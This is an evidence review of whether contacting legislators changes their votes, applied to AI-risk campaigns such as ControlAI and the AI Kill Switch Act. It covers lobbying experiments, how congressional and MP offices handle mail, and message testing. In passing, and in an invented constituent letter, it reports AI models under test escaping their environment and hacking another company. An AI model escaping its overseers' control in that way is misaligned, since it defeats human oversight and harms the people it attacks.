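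Legislators do not always want to be corrected about what their constituents think, though. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) ran two field experiments in which they invited 2,346 legislators to look at accurate data on their constituents' views. Only 11% of offices took up the offer in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those that looked at the data did not become more accurate in judging those views.

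Information changed votes in New Mexico but did not even change beliefs in Kalla and Porter's study, perhaps because of how and when it was delivered. Butler and Nickerson sent their survey results directly to legislators who were about to vote on the proposals in the survey, whereas Kalla and Porter offered a website that people had to visit. A call about a specific bill shortly before a vote is more like the New Mexico survey. A general message of concern about AI, sent when no vote is approaching, may be easier to ignore.

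Another obstacle is that the legislators who most need to hear from worried constituents may be the quickest to dismiss them. Bergan describes two survey experiments in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local policymakers a letter from an imaginary constituent, randomly varying whether it supported or opposed a controversial policy. Policymakers rated the writer as less knowledgeable when the writer disagreed with them.

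Calls could also work by making legislators fear for their seats, though Matsusaka (2025) offers some evidence against this. He compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. His evidence generally fits the theory that legislators represent voters because voters elect people who share their ideology. It gives little support to the theory that legislators follow voters to win re-election.

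If Matsusaka is right, a caller who threatens to vote for someone else has less leverage than it seems. His finding also counts against the information explanation, since a legislator who follows her own ideology has less use for news about her district. The finding and the explanation could both be true if legislators follow their ideology on most votes and constituents influence the few where it gives no clear answer. A state bill on school bullying could be one of those votes, though some Michigan Republicans opposed it because they thought it would promote gay rights.

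### Four lobbying experiments that found no effect

The main evidence on the other side is *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). The researchers worked with three advocates in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The advocates gave randomly selected legislators technical information about bills or budget items, and the researchers measured whether those legislators then publicly supported the measures. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's reported standard errors.

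| Advocate | Legislators in the study | Contact | Measure of support | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | 81 | Meeting in person | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 (−5.3 to +2.9) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | Two emails per issue | Tweeting support | −1.4 (−4.1 to +1.3) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | Email and post | Tweeting support | −0.9 (−4.2 to +2.4) |
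| President of a trade association, 2018 | 196 | Email | Tweeting support | 0.0 (nobody tweeted) |

None of the effects is distinguishable from zero, and the first three intervals are narrow enough to rule out an effect near 12 points. In the fourth result, none of the 96 contacted legislators tweeted, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

These results are consistent with the Michigan experiment, because the advocates were not speaking as constituents and told legislators about policy rather than about their constituents' opinions. Two of the three advocates were professionals. The third was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and campaigned on veterans' issues. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and at most one or two of them could have represented him.

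His case is still the most relevant one, because a volunteer who briefs legislators on AI policy would be doing much the same thing. The legislators knew him, he met them face to face, and no one else was lobbying on these bills. Even so, his briefings did not detectably increase the number of cosponsors. A volunteer's knowledge and personal commitment may not be enough to persuade a legislator who has no voters to think about.

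Camp and colleagues report that the same information did work when a legislative staff member delivered it, but their experiment is weak evidence for that claim. Support was 26.7% among legislators briefed by the staff member and 16.3% among those briefed by nobody. However, the staff member had by chance been assigned two popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated an effect of 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to +10. An earlier experiment with the same staff member found an effect of about 5 points, so the claim may still be true.

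The two college experiments also cannot show whether the request itself had any effect, because the lobbyist emailed every legislator to ask for a tweet. Only the selected group got the research sheet, so the comparison measures what the sheet added. The researchers fixed this problem in the fourth experiment by not contacting the control group.

The researchers suggest that lobbying might matter even though they found no effect. It might work earlier, while legislators are drafting a bill, or behind the scenes, in ways nobody tweets about. They also cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues (2022), in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyists took the staff out to dinner.

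Camp and colleagues report that a later experiment, Yan (2020), found no effect when an interest group's employee phoned state legislators, but some evidence of an effect when constituents did. This is the closest thing to a replication of the Michigan result, and it fits the view that legislators listen to constituents because they are constituents. However, "some evidence" does not establish a second effect as large as Michigan's 12 points.

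### Why the published effects are probably too large

In *Experiments in Advocacy*, a guide for campaigners, Magee (2020) says that grassroots lobbying works and that "small numbers of people can make a big difference". Taken at face value, the two Bergan experiments suggest this. But researchers who experiment on legislators cannot recruit more of them to enlarge the sample, as most medical trials can with patients.

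Suppose researchers target half of a legislature and leave the other half alone. If a share p of members would normally vote yes, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of legislators in the two halves. The margin is widest when the vote is evenly split (p = 0.5). The table gives the results for that case.

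| Legislature | Members | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 100 | ±20 points |
| Michigan, both chambers | 148 | ±16 points |
| New Hampshire House | 400 | ±10 points |
| US House | 435 | ±9 points |
| All US state legislatures together | About 7,400 | ±2 points |

A simple experiment of this kind would need about 3,100 legislators, seven times the number in the US House, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

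Researchers can reduce the margin by controlling for party and past votes, which predict most legislators' decisions. If these explained three-quarters of the variation in votes, the margin for Michigan would fall from 16 points to eight. Bergan and Cole controlled for both, which helps explain how they could detect an effect of 12 points.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that get noticed. In a simple experiment in a legislature the size of Michigan's, a measured effect would have to reach about 16 points to count as significant. If calls truly moved votes by five points and many teams ran this experiment, only about one in eleven would get a significant result, and nearly all of those would report an effect at least three times too large. If journals and campaigners paid attention only to the significant results, people would believe the exaggerated number.

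Nobody knows whether this happened with constituent contact. Journals did publish the four null results on lobbying, so such studies can get into print. But a campaign that lets researchers randomise its work has probably chosen a bill it thinks it can win, which could also make the published effects larger than typical ones. *Writing Your Representatives*, which strongly supports messaging campaigns, used smaller effects than the published ones in its model as a precaution.

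The New Mexico experiment shows how fragile such estimates can be. Legislators talk to each other, so some who never received survey results may have heard about them from colleagues. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the data in 2014 to allow for this and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice what Butler and Nickerson had estimated. Other researchers then tried to replicate his analysis and found a coding error.

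In a correction, *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2017) gave a revised best estimate that directly receiving the results lowered a legislator's support for the bill by 25 points, with an interval from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. Coppock concluded that the experiment was too small to detect whether information had spread between colleagues. The correction does not refute Butler and Nickerson's original finding, which rested on a different comparison, but it shows that an experiment in a single small legislature can settle little.

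Camp and colleagues raise a more general doubt, known as the "piranha problem". Party leaders, donors, lobbyists, the media and constituents all try to influence legislators. If each of them had a large, consistent and independent effect, legislators' positions would change far more than they do. Legislators must therefore ignore most appeals most of the time, including most phone calls. This suggests that 12 points is closer to the top of what calls can achieve than to the average, though it does not show that the Michigan calls failed.

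### How much of this applies to AI?

Bergan warns against generalising too far, because anti-bullying was a little-publicised issue on which the parties had no clear positions. He expects constituent contact to have less effect on issues that are more publicised and polarised. AI is now such an issue in some respects, since the news covers it constantly and the President has publicly opposed a ban on superintelligence. But the parties are not divided on every AI proposal. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act together, so calls about that bill have a better chance of reaching an undecided legislator than calls about the ban do.

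No published experiment appears to have tested whether constituent contact changes votes on an issue that dominates the news. The closest is a British study of People's Vote, a campaign against Brexit, which examined an earlier step: whether mass emails can get supporters to put pressure on politicians. In a summary published by LSE, the researchers call it the first large-scale experimental test of email mobilisation for lobbying legislators. British party leaders also control votes more tightly than American ones do, which is another reason not to expect an effect on MPs as large as the one in Michigan.

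Observational studies of Congress have mixed results. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked members' positions on the North American Free Trade Agreement before the 1993 vote. They found no evidence that members changed position as opinion in their districts changed, and they suspect that interest groups mattered more. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence Congress on AI, because the agreement, like AI policy, was prominent, technical and important to large companies.

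But publicity can also help constituents. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) analyses 666 votes in the US House between 2005 and 2018. Members who received more money from interest groups were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferences, and the link was stronger when events such as natural disasters distracted the public from politics. If the same holds for AI, heavy coverage makes it riskier for a member to side with a donor against constituents, even though it makes a single call less noticeable.

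Congressional offices also receive far more messages than state ones. *Writing Your Representatives* cites 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a member of Congress in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now, though its author could not trace the newer figure to a primary source. At 3,000 a week, the smallest target in Michigan, 22 calls over two weeks, would be less than 0.4% of an office's contacts. An office that logs calls by bill might still notice 11 calls a week about H.R. 9917 if it usually gets none.

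Sending more messages may not help. If ControlAI's 195,000 messages to US officials had all gone to Congress and been divided equally, each member would have received about 360. That is more than five times the largest target for calls per legislator in Michigan, where the 65-call group showed no more effect than the 22-call group. The first few dozen messages may produce most of the effect, or it may take far more messages to influence a member of Congress. The state experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

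Real campaigns will also differ from the experiments in who contacts whom. The researchers chose legislators at random, so the messages went to friendly and hostile offices alike. But in *Preaching to the Choir*, Broockman and Ryan (2016) found that people in states with one Democratic and one Republican senator preferred to contact the senator from their own party. In two field experiments, people were also more likely to sign a petition to that senator or to ask to call that senator's office. An AI campaign that relies on volunteers may therefore send many of its messages to legislators who already agree, and few to those whose votes are in doubt. A call from a worried constituent to a representative of the other party may be more useful than average, as long as the representative does not dismiss it.

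Legislators in New Hampshire and Michigan were also about to vote on a bill. The main AI bills in Congress have had no floor vote, so callers usually ask legislators to cosponsor them instead. The citizen advocate had no detectable effect on cosponsorship, and the earlier experiment that did find an effect used a legislative staff member. Constituents might do better than the advocate, but none of the experiments described here measured whether they can win cosponsors. Bergan and Cole also found few other campaigners working on the bullying bill, whereas large companies and well-funded groups are already lobbying over AI.

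The experiments are most relevant to AI bills in state legislatures, where members represent fewer people and hear from them less often. A caller who asks an undecided state legislator to vote yes on a named bill in the weeks before the vote does almost exactly what the Michigan callers did. Even there, it is more reasonable to expect an effect of a few percentage points than 12, and the effect could be close to zero if both parties have already taken sides.

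AI campaign groups could test whether contacting legislators changes votes by randomly choosing which undecided state legislators their supporters contact first, then comparing the votes. Bergan urged citizen groups to run experiments, and several AI groups already send messages through their own software. One state would have too few legislators to give a clear answer, but the groups could pool results from similar bills in many states. The method would work much less well in Congress, where even a vote of the whole House would leave a margin of error of several percentage points.

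## What kind of message do legislators' offices heed?

A message to a member of Congress goes first to an intern or a junior assistant. Most messages result in just a database entry and a standard reply, and the member may see only a count. Staff say that visits and personal letters have more influence than form messages. This is plausible, but the experiments on legislators' votes did not compare these kinds of contact.

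### Inside a congressional office

A member of the House usually has no more than 18 full-time staff, split between Washington and the district. *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compiles research on the subject, estimates that over a third of these staff handle constituents' messages about issues.

Staff first check that the sender is a constituent. Then they separate requests for help, such as with veterans' benefits, from opinions about policy. An intern or junior assistant logs each opinion, groups it with similar ones and assigns it to a colleague for a reply.

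That colleague is usually a legislative correspondent, whose job is to draft letters. If the office already has a reply on the subject, approval is largely a formality. If it doesn't, the chief of staff and the legislative director often help write one and almost always have to approve it. In one study that the post cites, 42% of members took part in approving new replies, compared with 28% for reusing old ones. A message that raises a question the office has never answered may therefore reach more senior people than one on a subject it has already addressed.

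Most offices (92%) compile a mail report for colleagues, most often weekly. About half of the reports list only the top issues, commonly the top three or five, and about a third list every issue with the number of contacts. Only 11% break the messages down into those for and against, and only 25% quote constituents.

So a person who writes about AI mostly adds one to a total. If the total is small, the subject may not make the list. One staff member said an issue seemed important when there were "enough to make a batch" of messages about it. Even when AI makes the list, the legislator would not learn from most reports whether the writers wanted or opposed a kill switch, although a staff member who had read the messages could explain.

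In 2013, 42% of congressional offices received fewer than 1,000 contacts a week, 39% received between 1,000 and 2,000, and 19% received more, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. These figures probably come from *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices* (Abernathy, 2015), which surveyed staff from 107 House offices. By 2020 the average House office was getting an estimated 65,000 emails a year, or 1,250 a week, not counting calls and letters. If six people shared those emails, each would have about 43 to handle every working day. Staff estimate that at least 66% of incoming messages are form emails, and the true share could be as high as 90%.

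The growth has been much steeper in some places. CSP Daily News, a trade publication, reports that emails and letters in one congressional district rose from 9,300 in 2001 to 123,000 in 2017, with no increase in staff.

Abernathy points out in *Managing constituent correspondence* that how much an office learns from its mail also depends on its filing system. An office that files everything about AI under "technology" can't tell its member how many people asked for a particular bill. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on a survey of staff from 26 offices, reports that earlier investigations found little evidence of any coherent route from constituents' messages to policy decisions. These samples are small, and practice varies widely between offices, but the findings are a reason not to assume that legislators read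 the letters themselves.

### Inside an MP's office

Each British MP employs a small team and decides how it handles mail. By convention, MPs act only for their own constituents, so staff look for a postal address and may ask for one before doing anything else. They then separate casework, such as requests for help with housing or benefits, from messages about policy. People who send the same campaign email usually get the same reply. Constituents can also ask their MP to forward their letter to the responsible minister and seek an answer.

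Much less is publicly known about how MPs' staff count policy emails, or how often they show MPs the count, than about the same practices in Congress, but there is clearer information on volume. Terry Jermy, a Labour MP, says that most MPs now get well over 200 emails a day, whereas MPs in the 1950s and 1960s got 12 to 15 letters a week. He was arguing for more caseworkers, which gave him a reason to stress the burden. If he is right, most MPs get at least 1,000 emails in a working week. That is about as many contacts as a typical House office received per week in 2013, though an MP represents roughly one-seventh as many people.

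According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, Vonnie Sandlan, who runs the office of the Labour MP Graeme Downie, said in late 2026 that her team had stopped answering automated "click to email your MP" campaigns to concentrate on individual constituents. It isn't clear whether the team still counts the campaign emails, and this is one office out of 650. But such a policy would affect campaigns like those run through ControlAI's UK email tool.

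### What staff say they heed

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, has repeatedly asked staff how much different kinds of contact might influence a member who has not made a firm decision. The table shows results from a slide in a foundation presentation published by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations. The results almost certainly come from the foundation's 2010 survey. *We're Doing It Right!*, published by the anti-poverty group RESULTS, gives matching figures and puts the sample at over 250 staff.

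| Kind of contact | Staff who said it had "some" or "a lot of" influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 97% |
| Contact from constituents' representatives | 96% |
| Personal letter | 90% |
| Personal email | 88% |
| Phone call | 86% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% |
| Form letter | 54% |
| Form email | 51% |
| Comment on social media | 42% |

In a survey of 250 people, the 37-point gap between personal and form emails is far too large to be chance, but the differences between personal letters, personal emails and calls could be. A constituent therefore has little reason to worry about which of those three to use.

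The figure for visits is less impressive than it looks because it combines two answers. RESULTS reports that 46% of staff said meetings had "a lot" of influence and 51% said "some", which could mean very little. In slides that the foundation prepared for the conservation group WWF, 54% of staff said constituents' visits had a lot of influence, while 7% said the same of lobbyists' visits. A House deputy chief of staff explained in the slides that meetings let staff ask questions and connect an issue to a person.

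The Congressional Management Foundation found similar results in its other surveys. In 2004, 99% of staff said that visits had at least some influence, and in 2015, 94% did. That year, 92% said the same of personal emails, according to Partnership for the Public Good's *Congressional Management Foundation Releases Report*. That page attributes more than 1,200 responses to congressional staff, but Roll Call's *Report Shows 'Untapped Power' of Constituent Advocacy* (2017) explains that they came from nine surveys of staff and four of citizen advocates over 12 years. Each percentage is therefore based on far fewer than 1,200 staff.

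Staff probably overstate how much attention they pay to constituents. Listening to voters is part of their job, and few people would tell a pollster that they neglect it. The question is also hypothetical. It is about what might influence an undecided member, and most members have made up their minds on most votes. Staff also cannot see how a member would have voted if nobody had visited. The sponsors of the foundation's 2017 report were an association of association executives and Broadnet, a company that sells telephone town-hall technology, and both benefit if people believe that contacting Congress works.

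Independent research by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) found that senior congressional staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted, and tended to see letters from businesses as more representative of constituents' preferences than letters from ordinary constituents. This is hard to reconcile with the 54% and 7% in the foundation's slides. Staff may sincerely prefer a visit from a constituent and still believe that the local employer better represents the district's views.

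Legislators' staff may also underrate form messages, which they understandably dislike because they create a lot of work. The New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form messages, and they appeared to change votes, though an email that matters in a state legislature could go unnoticed in Congress.

Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*, a summary of research on state legislators' offices, reports that many offices threw away messages from people who were not constituents. It also reports that personalised messages had the most impact, and that rural legislators were keener than urban ones on calls and visits.

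### Does it help to cite evidence?

Politicians tend to assume that a constituent who disagrees with them knows little about the subject. Bergan, who ran the New Hampshire experiment, worked with Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan to test whether constituents can counter this assumption. They showed a national sample of elected local officials an email from a fictional constituent about raising the minimum wage, randomly varying whether the writer supported or opposed the increase. In some versions the writer also said they had "read a lot about" the subject, and in others the writer summarised and cited a study.

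Officials rated writers who disagreed with them lower on all five qualities measured, including sincerity and how well the writer represented the community. They were more likely to think that a writer understood the issue if the writer cited a study, and this had a larger effect than just claiming to have read about the issue. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, reports finding no drawback to citing a study, since officials did not judge writers who did so to be less sincere or less typical of the community.

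As an experiment, this is better evidence than the staff surveys, but it measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their decisions about the minimum wage. The officials were also local, with less mail than members of Congress and more time to read a citation. A constituent can expect citing a source to earn some respect from whoever reads the letter, but it may not persuade the member. The veteran who briefed state legislators in person won no detectable support, which is a reason not to rely on information alone.

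Bergan adds that the guides he checked from groups such as the Sierra Club and the American Civil Liberties Union did not mention citing evidence. A writer who cites evidence may therefore stand out.

### When a machine writes the letter

A personal letter used to show that its writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. A chatbot can now write one in seconds, so staff learn much less about the sender from such a letter.

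Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices treated machine-written letters differently. In 2020 they had students write letters from the left and the right on six issues, then gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as examples to imitate. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, randomly choosing human-written or machine-written letters, and counted the replies.

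Legislators replied to AI-written letters almost as often as to letters written by people. The overall gap was about 2 percentage points, according to Kreps and Kriner's *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, while on policing, reproductive rights and taxes the AI-written letters got replies about 4 points less often. Some letters contained errors that suggested a machine had written them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

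A reply is weak evidence that anyone took the letter seriously. Kreps and Kriner assumed that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic message, but an office with a stock answer can send it to anyone. Their experiment does show that in 2020 staff could not reliably filter out machine-written mail. Staff would probably find this harder now, because today's models write much better than GPT-3 did.

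Staff are also more suspicious than they were in 2020. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* quotes Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, who told the Guardian, "Half the emails we receive are some form of AI." She called the work "definitely more taxing". Her figure is one caseworker's impression, and the reports are mostly about complaints and requests for help, where a chatbot can turn a short grievance into pages of doubtful legal argument. But a caseworker who reads many such emails may also suspect a polished letter about AI policy, even if a person wrote it unaided.

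In the same Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely less on the volume of mail and more on polls and town meetings. They also advise staff to be wary of letters with no specific details about the district. A constituent can include local details, but showing up in person is better still, because a chatbot can invent a plausible local anecdote.

It can still be reasonable to use AI to write to a politician, particularly to tidy up one's own reasons rather than to supply them. Sandlan herself accepted that it can help people who struggle to put their problems into words, according to Media Drum World.

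### Extinction or nearer harms?

Campaigners disagree about whether to open with the possibility that AI could kill everyone or with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children.

The case for emphasizing nearer harms rests mainly on two message tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) scored lowest.

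Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

The forced-choice method only ranks messages, so even the one that comes last might persuade people to act. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental-health theme. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore agree with the winning theme without writing to their legislators about it.

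A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the scores on an index out of 100:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
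| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The index probably measures the harms relative to each other, since the top one scored exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved almost nobody. Extinction did worst in both the British trial and the American survey. Jobs came first in the American survey but well behind environmental harms in the British trial, though the American survey had no environmental theme.

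Both tests also predate the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Loss of control was easier to dismiss as science fiction before then. Public reactions may have changed since, so somebody should repeat the tests.

Those who prefer to talk about extinction can cite a different set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The experiments tested critics' long-standing claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They involved 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

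Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, that concern rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest study. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, but the evidence is clearly against a large distraction effect on individuals.

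Hoes and Gilardi's result is weaker evidence about institutions. Parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and funders have limited money, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers both sides, notes that the result does not rule this out. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

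The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction does little to weaken other concerns, but it could still be a poor way to recruit volunteers. Recruiting on nearer harms is also risky, because legislators who hear about jobs and children may pass laws on those subjects that do nothing to keep a powerful system under control.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that these subjects are a long way from the rules that frontier AI needs, but argues that narrow causes can lead to broad laws. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, public anger helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which went far beyond the original complaint. This is a real precedent, but it was picked because it worked. The Act still deals with online harm, and a law against superintelligence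 would be a much bigger leap from a campaign about chatbots and children.

The message tests matter less to someone writing to a legislator than to a campaign group, because the researchers asked members of the public what would move them, and nobody asked congressional staff. More than 100 British parliamentarians have signed a ControlAI statement that warns of extinction, so the subject evidently doesn't deter every politician. It makes sense to lead with the harm that the bill is meant to prevent. For a bill about shutting down dangerous systems, that harm is loss of control, and the writer can now describe a real incident.

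### Two messages about the same bill

Both messages below are invented. In each, the writer asks a House member to support H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. The first is a typical form message.

> Dear Representative,
>
> I am writing to express my deep concern about artificial intelligence. Leading experts warn that AI could cause human extinction. Congress must act now to protect humanity. Please support strong AI safety legislation.
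>
> A concerned citizen

The second comes from a hospital pharmacist.

> Subject: Constituent asking you to cosponsor H.R. 9917
>
> Dear Representative Hall,
>
> I live in Springfield and work nights as a hospital pharmacist. Will you cosponsor H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act?
>
> In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science for policymakers, covers loss of control as one of the risks of these systems. Last year our dispensing software failed for nine hours and we filled every prescription by hand. We could at least switch it off and start again.
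>
> I'd also like to know whether you think the bill covers an escape that begins in a company's own test, as this one did.
>
> Anna Reyes, 12 Oak Street, Springfield

The evidence for the changes varies a lot.

| Change | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Gives a name and full address | Office practice. Staff check for constituents first, and Faunalytics reports that many state offices discard other mail |
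| Uses the writer's own words | Staff surveys. In NADO's slide, 88% of staff saw influence in personal emails and 51% in form emails |
| Cites a source | An experiment. Bergan found that it makes a writer seem better informed, but did not measure decisions |
| Describes an incident instead of extinction | Inference from message tests on the public. None of them tested this incident, or any message on staff |
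| Asks a question about the bill's scope | Inference from office procedure. Senior staff usually have to approve a new reply |
| Names the bill and makes the request early | Convention. PauseAI advises a specific request, which should also make the message easier to log |
| Tells a story from the writer's job | Convention, also from PauseAI. Some offices do quote unusual messages in their mail reports |
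| Stays short | Convention. Caseworkers' complaints about long AI-written emails make it more sensible |

The story has to be true, since a staff member may call to ask about it. The writer should also check the bill number, because a bill that lapses in January will get a new number if its sponsors reintroduce it.

The first message takes a minute to write, and the second might take half an hour. Nobody has tested whether the second is thirty times as useful, and in an office that only counts messages, the two may have the same effect. The extra effort makes most sense when the legislator is undecided and few other people are writing about the bill. Someone who would otherwise send nothing would do better to send the form message with their address on it.

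## Have campaigns won legislators over on AI risk?

ControlAI has persuaded well over 100 British parliamentarians to sign a statement about the dangers of superintelligence. Its paid staff probably won most of those signatures in meetings, and the group credits emails from the public with fewer than one in ten. Some signatories later proposed legislation, but none of it had become law by early December 2026.

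### From a cold approach to a signature

ControlAI started approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. About three staff do this work. They request meetings with politicians they have never met, explain why some experts think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the politicians to sign the group's statement. ControlAI publishes the names of those who sign and encourages them to act in Parliament, for example by tabling an amendment.

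The most detailed figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Ninety-three signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days later, so some of the 32 may no longer be legislators. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before meeting ControlAI, about 48.5% signed afterwards.

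That is a high success rate for a small group with an alarming message, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the request. The rate would be much lower among everyone the staff approached. The meetings cannot explain every signature. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different politician who had not already been won over, a rate of 48.5% would give only about 78 signatures. Most of the other 47 signatories must have signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

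ControlAI deserves most of the credit for the signatures, because legislators had to be shown the statement before they could sign it. When it started, only one sitting legislator in the world, Ted Lieu, had signed any statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza. It is much less clear whether the meetings changed anyone's mind or just gave already worried politicians something to sign, since ControlAI has no control group. In the American lobbying experiments, which had one, briefings had no detectable effect on legislators' public support.

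The statement also asks for less than ControlAI now does, since it doesn't mention the ban on superintelligence that the group is campaigning for. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs have called extinction risk a global priority, says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking their own party to do what it promised.

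A letter from September 2026 is a better guide to how many parliamentarians support a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Asking for a bill is a much stronger commitment than signing the statement, and the letter had over three-quarters as many backers as the statement had at Westminster by May. But the letter came two months after the Hugging Face breach, which may have persuaded some of them without any campaigning.

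### How much did citizens' emails add?

ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain. By May, its British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza and a co-author estimate that these emails alone won between five and ten signatories, which is one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

At one minute each, the emails took the public 17 to 33 hours in total for each signature. Three staff working full-time for 16 months would have put in about 7,700 hours, or roughly 65 for each of the remaining 115 to 120 signatures. On these figures, the emails took less labour per signature than the briefings. The comparison favours the emails, though, because staff also had to build the tool and recruit the subscribers.

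The figure of five to ten signatures from emails is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion either way. An MP who agrees to a meeting because constituents have written, and then signs, would count as a success for the briefing, which would understate the emails' effect. But an MP who signs after an email may also have heard about the campaign from a colleague, so the figure could also be too high. Each signature would have taken 5,000 emails if the true number were two, but only 500 if it were 20. ControlAI could reduce this uncertainty by randomising which MPs its subscribers write to.

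There is much better evidence on whether a campaign can get its supporters to write to legislators. In July 2019, the People's Vote campaign wanted a second referendum on Brexit and had 119,362 supporters on its email list whose MPs had not backed one. The campaign emailed a link to its "Write to your MP" tool to a randomly chosen four-fifths of them, as Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues report in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*. Within three days, 3.4% of those emailed had used the tool, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The researchers credit the email with about 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or nearly ten each.

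The campaign tried four versions of the email. Telling people that their MP disagreed with them, or that time was short, made no difference on average, though past donors were more likely to write when told that their MP disagreed. Baron, Foos and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops when the political stakes are high* that asking people to write mattered more than how the campaign asked.

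The experiment recorded only messages sent through the campaign's tool, so some people who got no email may have written to their MP another way. But traffic on WriteToThem, a popular independent site for contacting MPs, did not noticeably change that week, which suggests that most of the messages would not otherwise have been sent. One of the researchers worked for People's Vote at the time, but random assignment and an analysis plan published in advance make it unlikely that this biased the result.

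The study did not measure whether the messages changed any MP's position, and the second referendum never happened. If ControlAI asked its roughly 50,000 British subscribers once to email their MPs, the same response rate would produce about 1,700 emails, fewer than three per MP. Those emails would win about one signature, based on the evaluation's estimate.

Volunteers left to themselves prefer to write to politicians on their own side. People's Vote avoided this problem by emailing only supporters whose MPs disagreed with them, and an AI campaign could do the same. The response rate is less encouraging for someone without a mailing list, since it takes about 30 emailed requests to produce one extra message. Asking friends in person might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

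### Is ControlAI faster than other campaigns?

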